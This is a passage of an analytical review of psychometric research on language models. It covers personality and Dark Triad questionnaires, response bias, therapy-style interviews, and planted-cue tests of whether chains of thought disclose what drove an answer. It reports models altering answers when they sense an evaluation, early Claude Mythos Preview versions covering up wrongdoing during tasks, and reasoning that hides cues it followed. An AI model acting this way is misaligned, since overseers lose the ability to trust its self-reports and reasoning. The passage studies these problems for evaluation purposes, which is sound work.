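*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of questionnaires. Nature Machine Intelligence published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The team tested 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several sizes of Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2.

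Checking a questionnaire's validity requires many respondents whose scores differ, but a single model gives roughly one set of answers. The team therefore varied the prompt, combining 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale. They treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a separate respondent. Each respondent answered 419 items: 300 from one Big Five questionnaire, 44 from another, and the rest from 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity.

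The first check was reliability, here meaning whether answers to items for the same trait rise and fall together. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model had values in the mid to high 0.90s with post-training and from −0.55 to 0.67 without it.

The team then checked validity in three ways:

- Scores for the same trait should agree across the two questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest PaLM model with post-training, and about zero for Llama 2 without it.
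- Scores for different traits should agree much less, and the team wanted a gap of at least 0.40. GPT-4o's gap was 0.48. For GPT-3.5 it was only 0.28, which means that its scores on different traits still correlated at about 0.56.
- Scores should relate to other tests as they do in people. Agreeableness, for example, should go with low aggression. In the larger models with post-training it did.

In a further experiment, the prompts assigned a personality using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers that set nine levels of each trait. The largest PaLM model's scores moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The team also told four models to write social media posts under the same prompts, and software that infers personality from text rated the posts. Questionnaire scores and ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

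These results show that a capable model with post-training can maintain a described character across hundreds of separate items and in another writing task. Models without post-training mostly couldn't. But the respondents were prompts rather than models, so a high correlation means that changing the prompt moves two measurements together. It doesn't show that the model has a personality of its own when no prompt describes one. Serapio-García told St John's College, Cambridge that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts".

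Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reported in November 2026 on a study in which seven models and 70 people described themselves by answering questionnaires and open questions in German. Each model was run ten times and gave fairly stable accounts from run to run. The models presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The models were old by the time the study came out. Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, and the others, which include ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3, from 2024 or earlier.

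Ten people also read the self-descriptions without knowing who had written them, and tended to rate the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait. The raters judged each model only by its own self-description, so their ratings are not independent support. Post-training for courtesy would tend to produce stable, flattering self-descriptions.

### Dark Triad questionnaires

Other researchers tested models directly for the Dark Triad, three antisocial traits: narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement), Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation) and psychopathy. The Short Dark Triad questionnaire measures each trait with nine items.

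Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave this questionnaire to four OpenAI models and a small Llama 2 model. They put the answer options in every possible order and averaged the results. For comparison, they used ten earlier studies with 7,863 human participants in total.

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
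| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| People | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Li and colleagues concluded in their abstract that all the models show a darker personality than people, but GPT-4 scored lower than people on psychopathy. They also concluded that post-training had made the OpenAI models more Machiavellian and narcissistic than GPT-3, although their language became less toxic.

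The questionnaire's design could also explain the high scores. Only five of its 27 items are reverse-scored, according to *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026). The list of items in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) shows that three of the five belong to narcissism and none to Machiavellianism, which leaves two for psychopathy. A respondent who answered 4 to every item without reading it would therefore score 4.0 on Machiavellianism, 3.3 on narcissism and 3.6 on psychopathy, well above the human averages. Some of the Machiavellianism items also describe ordinary prudence, such as "It's not wise to tell your secrets", and an assistant trained to be careful with private information might well agree with them. Li and colleagues' scoring added to the problem by counting a reply that merely repeated the statement as agreement.

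They also trained the Llama 2 model on questions and answers from a Big Five questionnaire, and its Dark Triad scores then fell. They presented this as a way to make models safer, but the model may only have learned to give better answers to questionnaires.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, on about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. Each situation came with four possible responses, two of which fitted the trait, and a model's score was how often it chose one of those two. Under a neutral instruction, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism and lower on narcissism. Most scored close to zero on psychopathy, though Mistral Large 3 did not.

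Popa and colleagues then changed only the introduction. Most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell when it described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and most rose when it described a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees. Explicitly telling the models to project a ruthless profile for that post had a far larger effect, adding more than 70 percentage points to most models' scores on both traits. Under the explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer to a large share of the items, particularly in a version about a court assessment. The answers it did give shifted as much as almost any other model's.

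A questionnaire cannot diagnose a sociopath if one paragraph of text changes the scores this much. A friendly system playing a ruthless manager at a user's request could easily score worse than a sociopathic one that was trying to pass. Unlike the Psychopathy Checklist, these tests don't use a record of past behaviour. The same difficulty arises when researchers give questionnaires during therapy-style conversations or to models deliberately trained to have a bad character.

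### What else the answers measure

People filling in a questionnaire tend to make themselves look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency when they gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes the pattern as a shift towards the desirable end of each trait once a model can infer that it is being evaluated.

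Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that standard questionnaire items contain plain verbal clues to the trait they measure. When the team rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, models answered less consistently across items for the same trait. Some of the consistency that looks like a stable disposition therefore seems to come from models recognising which trait is being tested. Reversed items don't correct this bias, because a model that presents itself as calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things".

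Sühr and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and found that they tended to agree with statements more than people usually do. According to Popa and colleagues, the models often agreed both that they were extroverted and that they were introverted.

Sühr and colleagues also tested whether the answers had the expected factor structure. In people, answers to the items form five clusters, one for each trait, which is much of the reason psychologists speak of five traits. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, so a score labelled "extraversion" may be an average of largely unrelated answers. Sühr and colleagues suggested that the models' tendency to agree might come from post-training, since human graders may prefer models that agree with them.

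Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this kind of bias matters. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and a large set of tests of risk-taking. Suppose that F is a respondent's average answer to a trait's ordinary items and R the average answer to its reversed items, before any subtraction from 6. On a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3,

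trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A calm person might answer 2 to the items about worrying and 4 to the items about staying calm. That gives a neuroticism score of 2 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a neuroticism score of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of +1.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high average on the ordinary items (F) will have a low average on the reversed items (R), so F and R will correlate negatively. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people but +0.68 among the 56 models, so models that gave high numbers to the ordinary items also tended to give high numbers to the reversed ones. In Meyer and colleagues' framework, the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism that share is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five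 traits it ranges from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

This bias can make a bad test look reliable. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally read as a sign of a coherent trait. This consistency disappeared when half the items were reversed. The pattern held under ten ways of presenting the items and also appeared in tasks that ask for a choice instead of a self-description. For example, if the risky lottery in a gambling task is always option B, a model that favours B will look like a risk-taker.

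Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so the bias wasn't always towards agreement. This counts against Sühr and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show what the cause is.

The 81–90% figure only describes differences between models, so if post-training had made all 56 equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to it even though every model had the trait. Also, 46 of the 56 were small open models, with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half the bias of the open ones across the tests, but more than twice the average person's.

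A model's scores also depend on the questionnaire's wording and format. Popa and colleagues cite experiments by Gupta and colleagues in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or reordering the options, substantially changed the scores of ChatGPT and Llama models. Contreras measured the same tendencies with plain statements and with short scenarios, and the two rankings of the models were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07).

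However, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated testing reveals stable differences in scores between models. These differences can help identify a model from its answers, though less well when the language changes. This is consistent with Meyer and colleagues' results, because a lasting preference for high numbers is also stable and specific to a model, even though it isn't a personality.

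The last fault comes from the training text. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that items from the Big Five Inventory appear word for word on web pages, so a model may have memorized which answers go together. Meyer and colleagues found less bias on the personality questionnaire (an average of 0.30) than on the risk tests (0.51), and suggest that the training text may contain more about the personality questionnaire. Familiarity could therefore make a questionnaire seem more valid even if the model has no more of the trait.

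### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire with all these faults could still be useful if its scores predicted what models do. Han and colleagues tested this in 2025 and called the result a "personality illusion". *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as finding that models produced coherent personality profiles that failed to predict their choices in behavioural tasks.

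Song and colleagues found much the same in a setting closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real queries from users and advice columns, each with five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular traits and values. The team measured the probability that eight open models assigned to each reply, and used these probabilities to rank the Big Five personality traits for each model. Two Big Five questionnaires gave rankings similar to each other, with an average correlation of 0.77, but these correlated at only 0.26 and 0.11 with the rankings from the replies. A ranking of five traits is crude, and the models had not written the replies, but in people the questionnaires did help predict which replies they identified with.

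The results for decisions are similar. For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed 11 small decision tasks and kept only those in which people's decisions matched their questionnaire scores to some degree. In each task, the respondent gives a number, such as how many points to allocate, and then a reason. A language model rates the two together on a scale from 1 to 5. The average squared difference between questionnaire and decisions was 0.445 for people, equivalent to a difference of about two-thirds of a point. For the largest Qwen3 model tested, it was 1.541, equivalent to about one and a quarter points. The smallest Qwen3 model had a lower figure than people, but only because both its answers and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale.

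One possible explanation is that the Big Five describe people, and language models may differ from one another in other ways. Contreras, an independent researcher, tested this by writing a 300-item questionnaire for models. The items cover behaviours such as refusing harmless requests, adding unwanted disclaimers and giving in to the user. From the answers of 25 models by 17 developers, he derived five new traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with alphas of at least 0.93.

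To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human and machine ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways observers could see. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

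Of the five traits, guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet they correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Self-reports and human ratings showed much of a correlation only for verbosity, at 0.40, and the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. That correlation also had little to do with length, since models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words than the others.

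The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, roughly how well they adapt to the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models and at 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used only language models as judges might conclude that this part of the questionnaire worked. The difference comes from a single test with 25 models, which is enough to justify caution about such judges but not to establish the result.

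Twenty requests cover only a narrow range of behaviour, and none of them tempted a model to misbehave. But the result does rule out the excuse that the questionnaire covered the wrong traits.

Kocielnik and colleagues raised a different objection. Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a specific intention predict them much better, with correlations of around 0.47. A broad item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific one would ask how carefully the respondent intends to turn over cards in a particular game. The team wrote specific questions for four tasks: a card game about risk, a test of giving in to social pressure (sycophancy), a test of whether stated confidence is accurate (honesty), and a word-association test of stereotypes. They ran 11 models through each task under varying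 settings and checked whether a model acted more carefully in the runs where it had stated more careful intentions.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was 0.40, within the range for people. It was highest for honesty (0.67), followed by sycophancy (0.47) and the card game (0.22). On stereotypes the correlation was negative (−0.59), so the more firmly a model stated that it meant to avoid bias, the more its answers followed the stereotype. Including that task lowers the overall average to 0.25. Over all the tasks, models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Big Five questions were asked in the same conversation as the task, their best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none of them differed reliably from zero.

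A correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour within one conversation is weak evidence of a disposition, because the model can read its earlier answers while it does the task. Kocielnik and colleagues noticed that asking a model to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses in the card game, tended to make it adopt that policy, so they repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation persisted for stereotypes and to some extent for honesty, but collapsed for sycophancy.

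How consistently the model behaved explains much of this pattern. Its performance on the stereotype task was nearly identical from one conversation to the next, its honesty was partly consistent, and its sycophancy was not consistent at all. No questionnaire can predict a tendency that changes with every conversation, so the poor result for sycophancy may be due less to the questions than to the lack of a stable level of sycophancy to measure.

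### Why the positive case looks so different

The correlation of 0.67 that Serapio-García and colleagues found and the 0.09 that Contreras found answer different questions, since each study compared different things.

| Study | What the correlation runs across | Link between answers and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Prompts that assign different personalities to one model | 0.67 |
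| Contreras | 25 models with no assigned personality | 0.09 |
| Song and colleagues | Five traits within one model, with no assigned personality | 0.26 and 0.11 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, Big Five questions | Settings of one model, same conversation | 0.07 at best on three tasks |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, specific questions | Settings of one model, same conversation | 0.40 on three tasks |

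In the first study the same prompt sets the personality for both the questionnaire and the social media posts. Suppose that both measurements equal the assigned level plus some independent noise. If V is the variance of the assigned levels and E the variance of the noise in each measurement, the two will correlate at

V / (V + E)

When V is twice E, the correlation is 0.67, even if the model has no personality of its own. V was large by design because the prompts ran from one extreme of a trait to the other. Without assigned personalities, V is only whatever real differences remain, and if these are small compared with the noise, the correlation will be close to zero.

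The results also depended on which behaviour was tested. Writing a post as a talkative person and agreeing that one is talkative both describe the same character in words, so a model that can do one can probably do the other. A model's decisions seem harder to change. Yang and colleagues found that, in most models, assigned personalities showed up more consistently in questionnaire answers than in decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that describing a persona made a model's answers more consistent between conversations but did not make its behaviour match those answers.

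Serapio-García and colleagues were right that questionnaires can measure how well a model takes on a character, which is useful to a developer who wants a cheerful tutor. But questionnaires are a poor guide to how a model will treat people when nobody has described a character for it. A shop manager could ask the refund model whether it intends to pay valid claims, and its answer might well influence how it handles the next claim in the same conversation. Most customers, though, will open a new conversation, where the model hasn't seen the question or its answer.

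## Clinical interviews with chatbots

An assessor can learn more from a clinical interview than from a questionnaire. The interview can last for hours, and the assessor can press an evasive client, return to a topic later and notice how the client treats them. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have interviewed several commercial chatbots this way, and a psychiatrist has interviewed a single model at its developer's invitation.

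### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude as therapy clients for up to four weeks, using a method they call PsAIch. They first released results in December 2025. A researcher played the therapist and asked questions from an online list for practitioners about early experiences, relationships, self-criticism and failure. The researcher promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard" and followed up on whatever themes it raised, but no prompt described training as painful.

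ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all described it that way to some degree. ChatGPT described a conflict between helping people and stopping them, and shame over its mistakes. Grok traced its caution to early post-training, when it kept hitting "invisible walls". Gemini gave the darkest account, comparing its first training to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and its post-training to growing up with strict parents. It called red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, "gaslighting on an industrial scale".

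The models then answered about 20 clinical and personality questionnaires while still in the client role. They received each questionnaire either one item at a time or in a single prompt. The table gives scores for one version of each chatbot, with the item-by-item score first.

| Scale and range | ChatGPT (Extended Thinking) | Grok 4 Expert | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), 0–21 | 12, then 0 whole | 7, then 0 | 15, then 19 |
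| Worry, 16–80 | 80, then 16 | 27, then 16 | 76, then 80 |
| Compulsive habits, 0–72 | 24, then 0 | 19, then 0 | 65, then 53 |
| Dissociation, 0–100 | 23, then 0 | 0, then 32 | 88, then 54 |
| Shame after trauma, 0–72 | 3, then 1 | 47, then 1 | 72, then 66 |

In people, an anxiety score of 10 counts as moderate and 15 as severe, so Gemini 3.0 Pro was in the severe range both times. It also got the highest possible shame score. Gemini 3.0 Fast scored 1 on the same shame scale when given the items one at a time and 49 when given the whole questionnaire at once. Khadangi and colleagues treat the human thresholds as reference points and do not diagnose the models.

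When shown a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini often kept reporting symptoms after identifying the test. The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* connects the healthier answers to earlier findings that models change their behaviour when they suspect an evaluation. A person hiding symptoms from a doctor would show the same pattern, but so would a model that stopped playing a patient once the prompt looked like a form. Grok's answers weren't always healthier, though. Its dissociation score rose when it saw the whole questionnaire, and Grok 4 Fast's score on an autism scale rose from 15 to 40 out of 50.

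Claude repeatedly turned down the client role. It said that it had no feelings, refused to treat the questionnaires as measures of its inner experience and directed the therapist's concern back to the user. *Chatbots in therapy*, a news report on the study, lists Claude with the other three as showing signs of anxiety, but Khadangi and colleagues give no clinical scores for Claude. They recommend this kind of refusal for mental health products. The AI researcher Andrey Kormilitzin warns in the same news report that distressed replies could reinforce distress in vulnerable users. The refusal is weak evidence about Claude's character, though, because post-training can teach a model either to decline a role or to accept it.

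### Whether the stories are more than role-play

Khadangi and colleagues argue that playing a patient cannot fully explain these stories. They think the models consistently tend to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, and that the interviewer's manner determines whether the description sounds like a confession or a technical account. They do not claim that the models suffer.

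A July 2026 revision adds 525 sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to test this. The researchers counted eleven themes in the answers, such as shame and fear of replacement, with the experimental conditions hidden during coding. When they asked each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers could not build up into a story, the models still produced 96% as many themes. Telling a model partway through that it did not see its training as punishment had no detectable effect. The themes also came up in a mock performance review that involved no therapist or client.

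In another experiment, the models took the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, one item at a time, after interviews in four styles, with 25 sessions for each.

| Interview style | Mean anxiety score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | None |
| Interviewer who invites the model to deny having feelings | 0.00 | None |

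The models named the questionnaire correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognising a test evidently doesn't always lead to healthy answers. (The researchers asked about this only after the last item, however, and a model may not have identified the test while answering.)

The main objection to the stronger reading is that the model takes the content of its story from the therapist's questions and the form from its training text, which includes memoirs of trauma, therapy worksheets and a great deal of writing about AI. The published prompts support this objection. Each setup told the model which product it was, and the first question asked about its earliest "days". For a chatbot, training is almost the only possible answer. Later questions asked about a recurring fear and a time when it had "failed". The question about how the model related to the people who evaluate or rely on it drew the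 most themes, about 4.5 per answer, and pressure from evaluation was one of the themes being counted. In the cognitive therapy sessions, the therapist also told the model after each of thirteen answers to find a part that sounded like a "global negative belief". The anxiety questionnaire came straight afterwards.

Most of the new controls still include these questions. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answers but not the assigned role or the question about fear. First answers contained an average of 2.33 themes whether or not the conversation would continue. Khadangi and colleagues give this match some weight, but it was to be expected, because a model answering the first question has received the same text in both conditions. The correction mentioned shame and punishment, which they acknowledge may have brought the themes back. The performance review asked models what failures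 they worried about. Some of the themes are also true of chatbots, which have limits and are evaluated.

The anxiety scores fit role-play better than a lasting anxious state, which should have left some trace in the neutral interviews. But in those interviews the researchers changed the interviewer's tone, called the model a "respondent" instead of a client, and told it to avoid emotional reassurance and extra narrative. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

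Khadangi and colleagues are probably right that models return to the same subjects without a therapist to prompt them, but role-play can be stable too. If post-training gives a network a lasting Assistant character, as Marks and colleagues propose, that character may tell much the same story about itself wherever it is asked. The stories also varied little between companies. On a measure where 1 means identical proportions of themes, each pair of chatbot families scored about 0.95 to 0.97. Shared questions and shared public writing about AI would easily explain this similarity, though the companies also use similar training methods.

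### The psychiatric assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, describes a different kind of interview, in which Anthropic gave an external psychiatrist about 20 hours with an early version of the model. The company later released the model only to selected partners. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) describes Anthropic as one of the AI companies most open to the idea that AI might be conscious. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a favourable report, so although the psychiatrist was external, the assessment was not independent in the way a court-ordered one would be.

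The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind behaviour. The client says whatever comes to mind, without worrying about politeness, and the therapist interprets it. Each block of therapy totalled four to six hours, with three or four half-hour sessions a week. The model had access to the whole conversation within a block, but not to earlier blocks.

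The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy neurotic organization". In psychodynamic terms, a "neurotic" person worries and has inner conflicts but keeps a firm grip on reality; the borderline and psychotic levels are more serious. The model's main concerns were loneliness and lack of continuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. It showed good impulse control and a mildly unclear sense of identity, and it was "hyper-attuned" to the therapist's every word. The psychiatrist noted no unethical or antisocial behaviour.

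The psychiatrist also wrote a test of psychological defences, such as denial and rationalisation, with 75 control prompts and 400 emotionally charged prompts intended to provoke a defence. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies using a clinical rubric. It identified a defence in 15% of replies from Claude Opus 4, 4% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% from Mythos Preview. The decline could mean that newer models are better adjusted, but post-training may equally have made them better at writing replies that a clinician, or a related model, considers well adjusted.

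Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and warns that its implications for real-world behaviour are hard to predict, because Claude is not human. The card also lists as limitations that Claude has no memory between conversations and no ordinary life history, and it does not treat psychodynamic concepts as evidence that the model works as people do. It still predicts that Claude will be conscientious and is likely to evaluate its own behaviour and reasoning accurately. The second prediction goes well beyond the evidence from the interviews, because the psychiatrist never compared the model's explanations with the actual causes of its behaviour.

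In a separate assessment in the same card, Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, did compare some of the model's statements with its choices. It interviewed two other early versions of the model 259 times and ran automated tests. The model was fairly consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but for harmless tasks these statements only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say that it liked complex, creative work and then pick something simple and concrete. Its statement that it did some tasks reluctantly matched its behaviour better. In tests, it would write upbeat corporate prose when instructed to, but often declined when told that the user didn't care whether it got done.

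Eleos also found that the model's beliefs about itself closely matched a section of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic aimed its post-training at that character, so a coherent self-description in an interview may largely repeat the developer's own text. The training may also help explain why Mythos Preview spoke so readily to a psychiatrist when Claude had refused the client role in Luxembourg, although the two models and settings differed in other ways.

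### How to tell a history from a script

Better neutral interviews would be the easiest control to add. Testers could keep the client role, the questions and the length of the answers the same, and change only the therapist's warmth before giving the anxiety questionnaire. In a second set of interviews, they could keep the warmth and remove the questions about fear and failure. If the scores were high only when the interview included both the warmth and those questions, the interview would be producing them.

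Telling a chatbot that it is a different model would test where its stories about itself come from. Gemini told its therapist that a "100 Billion Dollar Error" about the James Webb telescope had changed its personality. Google did lose about $100 billion in market value in 2023 after its chatbot Bard, Gemini's predecessor, made a mistake about the telescope, and newspapers covered the story widely. If Grok told the same story after a tester introduced it as Gemini, the "memory" would clearly be public knowledge attached to a product's name. Khadangi and colleagues list alternative identities among the experiments still to do.

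Only one psychiatrist assessed Mythos Preview, and knew it was an AI, so we don't know whether another would have reached the same conclusions. Several clinicians could assess transcripts independently, without knowing which came from a model speaking as itself and which from a model playing a client with an invented past. They would need to judge more than realism, because clinicians in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) found the journal entries of simulated patients highly authentic, and one compared them to what real clients write or say. Resistance may be a better clue, since *PatientAct* (2026) reports that simulated clients are too compliant, whereas real ones don't simply answer and disclose. By that standard, a model that produces eight to twelve sentences of confession on request looks like a simulation. The psychiatrist read Mythos Preview's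 close attention to the therapist as part of its personality, but developers also train assistants to be attentive in this way.

A developer could go further and check a model's account against its training. For example, it could train two copies that differ in one unpublished respect, such as how severely graders penalised refusals, and ask each about its past. If the copies described the difference correctly, and neither could have read about it or worked it out from its own replies, there would be some reason to treat their accounts as reports of their training. Gemini's story about strict parents is not specific enough to check in this way.

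### What an interview adds without a file

These interviews provide little evidence of whether a system is sociopathic. The Luxembourg questionnaires focused on distress and had no psychopathy scale. They did include two empathy tests, and Gemini scored 51 to 57 out of 64 on one and 26 to 36 out of 80 on the other. The two scores can't be compared directly, and neither is much use without a record of how Gemini treats people.

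The psychiatrist's finding of no antisocial behaviour is similarly weak evidence that the system is friendly. A sociopathic system would gain nothing by mistreating a therapist, so it could be agreeable for 20 hours almost as easily as a friendly one. An attempt to manipulate the therapist would be more informative, provided that the interview had not prompted the model to play a manipulator.

Developers could compile more complete records than those forensic psychologists rely on, because they can log what a model does and repeat the same situation. An assessor who had read the logs could ask the model about a particular incident and compare its answer with what happened. Anthropic had suitable incidents to ask about, since the same card describes early versions of Mythos Preview covering up wrongdoing during tasks.

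## Testing stated reasons from the outside

A tester can check a model's stated reasons without looking inside the network. The tester changes something that may have caused an answer, sees whether the answer changes, and compares the result with the explanation. Maier's experiment with the swinging cord worked this way. With the refund model, a tester could delete the receipt number from a valid claim. If the model then refuses to pay, its remark about fairness left out a factor that affected its decision.

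### How a planted-cue test works

Most of these experiments plant the cause in advance:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again in a new conversation, adding a cue that favours a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the cued option.
4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the cue.

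Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, the model switches to the cued option on 200 of them, and its explanations for 60 of those 200 answers mention the cue. The disclosure rate is 60/200, or 30%. The other 800 questions don't count, because the cue made no visible difference to the answer.

Some of the 200 switches may be due to chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice. If the model would have switched to the same option on 20 of those questions without the cue, then it is accurate to leave the cue out of those 20 explanations. A model that mentioned the cue every time it caused the switch, and only then, would score 90%.

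### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option in the prompt's examples always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often chose B on a new question and argued for it in detail, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings had similarly overlooked the influence of position.

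In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The six kinds of cue included a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer placed in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models use the cues more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

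Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the same six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Disclosure rates were lowest for cues that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and cues that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected them to be lowest for metadata and for cues that exploit a grader.

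Cues in exam questions are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in a setting closer to an assistant's work. The model answers a question with two defensible sides, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue in either the user's message or a tool result, such as an email search, shows which side the user favours. The cue either states the preference outright or leaves the model to infer it from the raw messages.

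For answers that sided with the user, the team counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably narrow this gap.

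Part of this gap may come from coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the condition, and a model that ignored the cue and picked one of two sides would agree with the user about half the time. It would not have decided to side with the user, so it would have no such decision to disclose. If cues from tools influenced the answers less, more of the agreement would be accidental, and the disclosure rate would fall even if the models hid nothing. Gema and colleagues left out scenarios where a model took a firm side without any cue, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

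Deciding whether an explanation mentions a cue is also difficult. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of mention that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the cue was the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and so do comparisons between studies that used different classification methods.

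Another problem, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, is that the test only works on models that follow the cue, and newer, more capable models increasingly don't. In a summary of that work, they add that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the cues reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores a professor's note gives better answers, but the test then can't show whether it is open about the influences it does follow.

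### What the reasoning text does

Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought to explain how a model works or as a safety check. They hold that a faithful chain of thought should do more than mention a cue: the answer should depend on its steps, and no critical cause should be missing.

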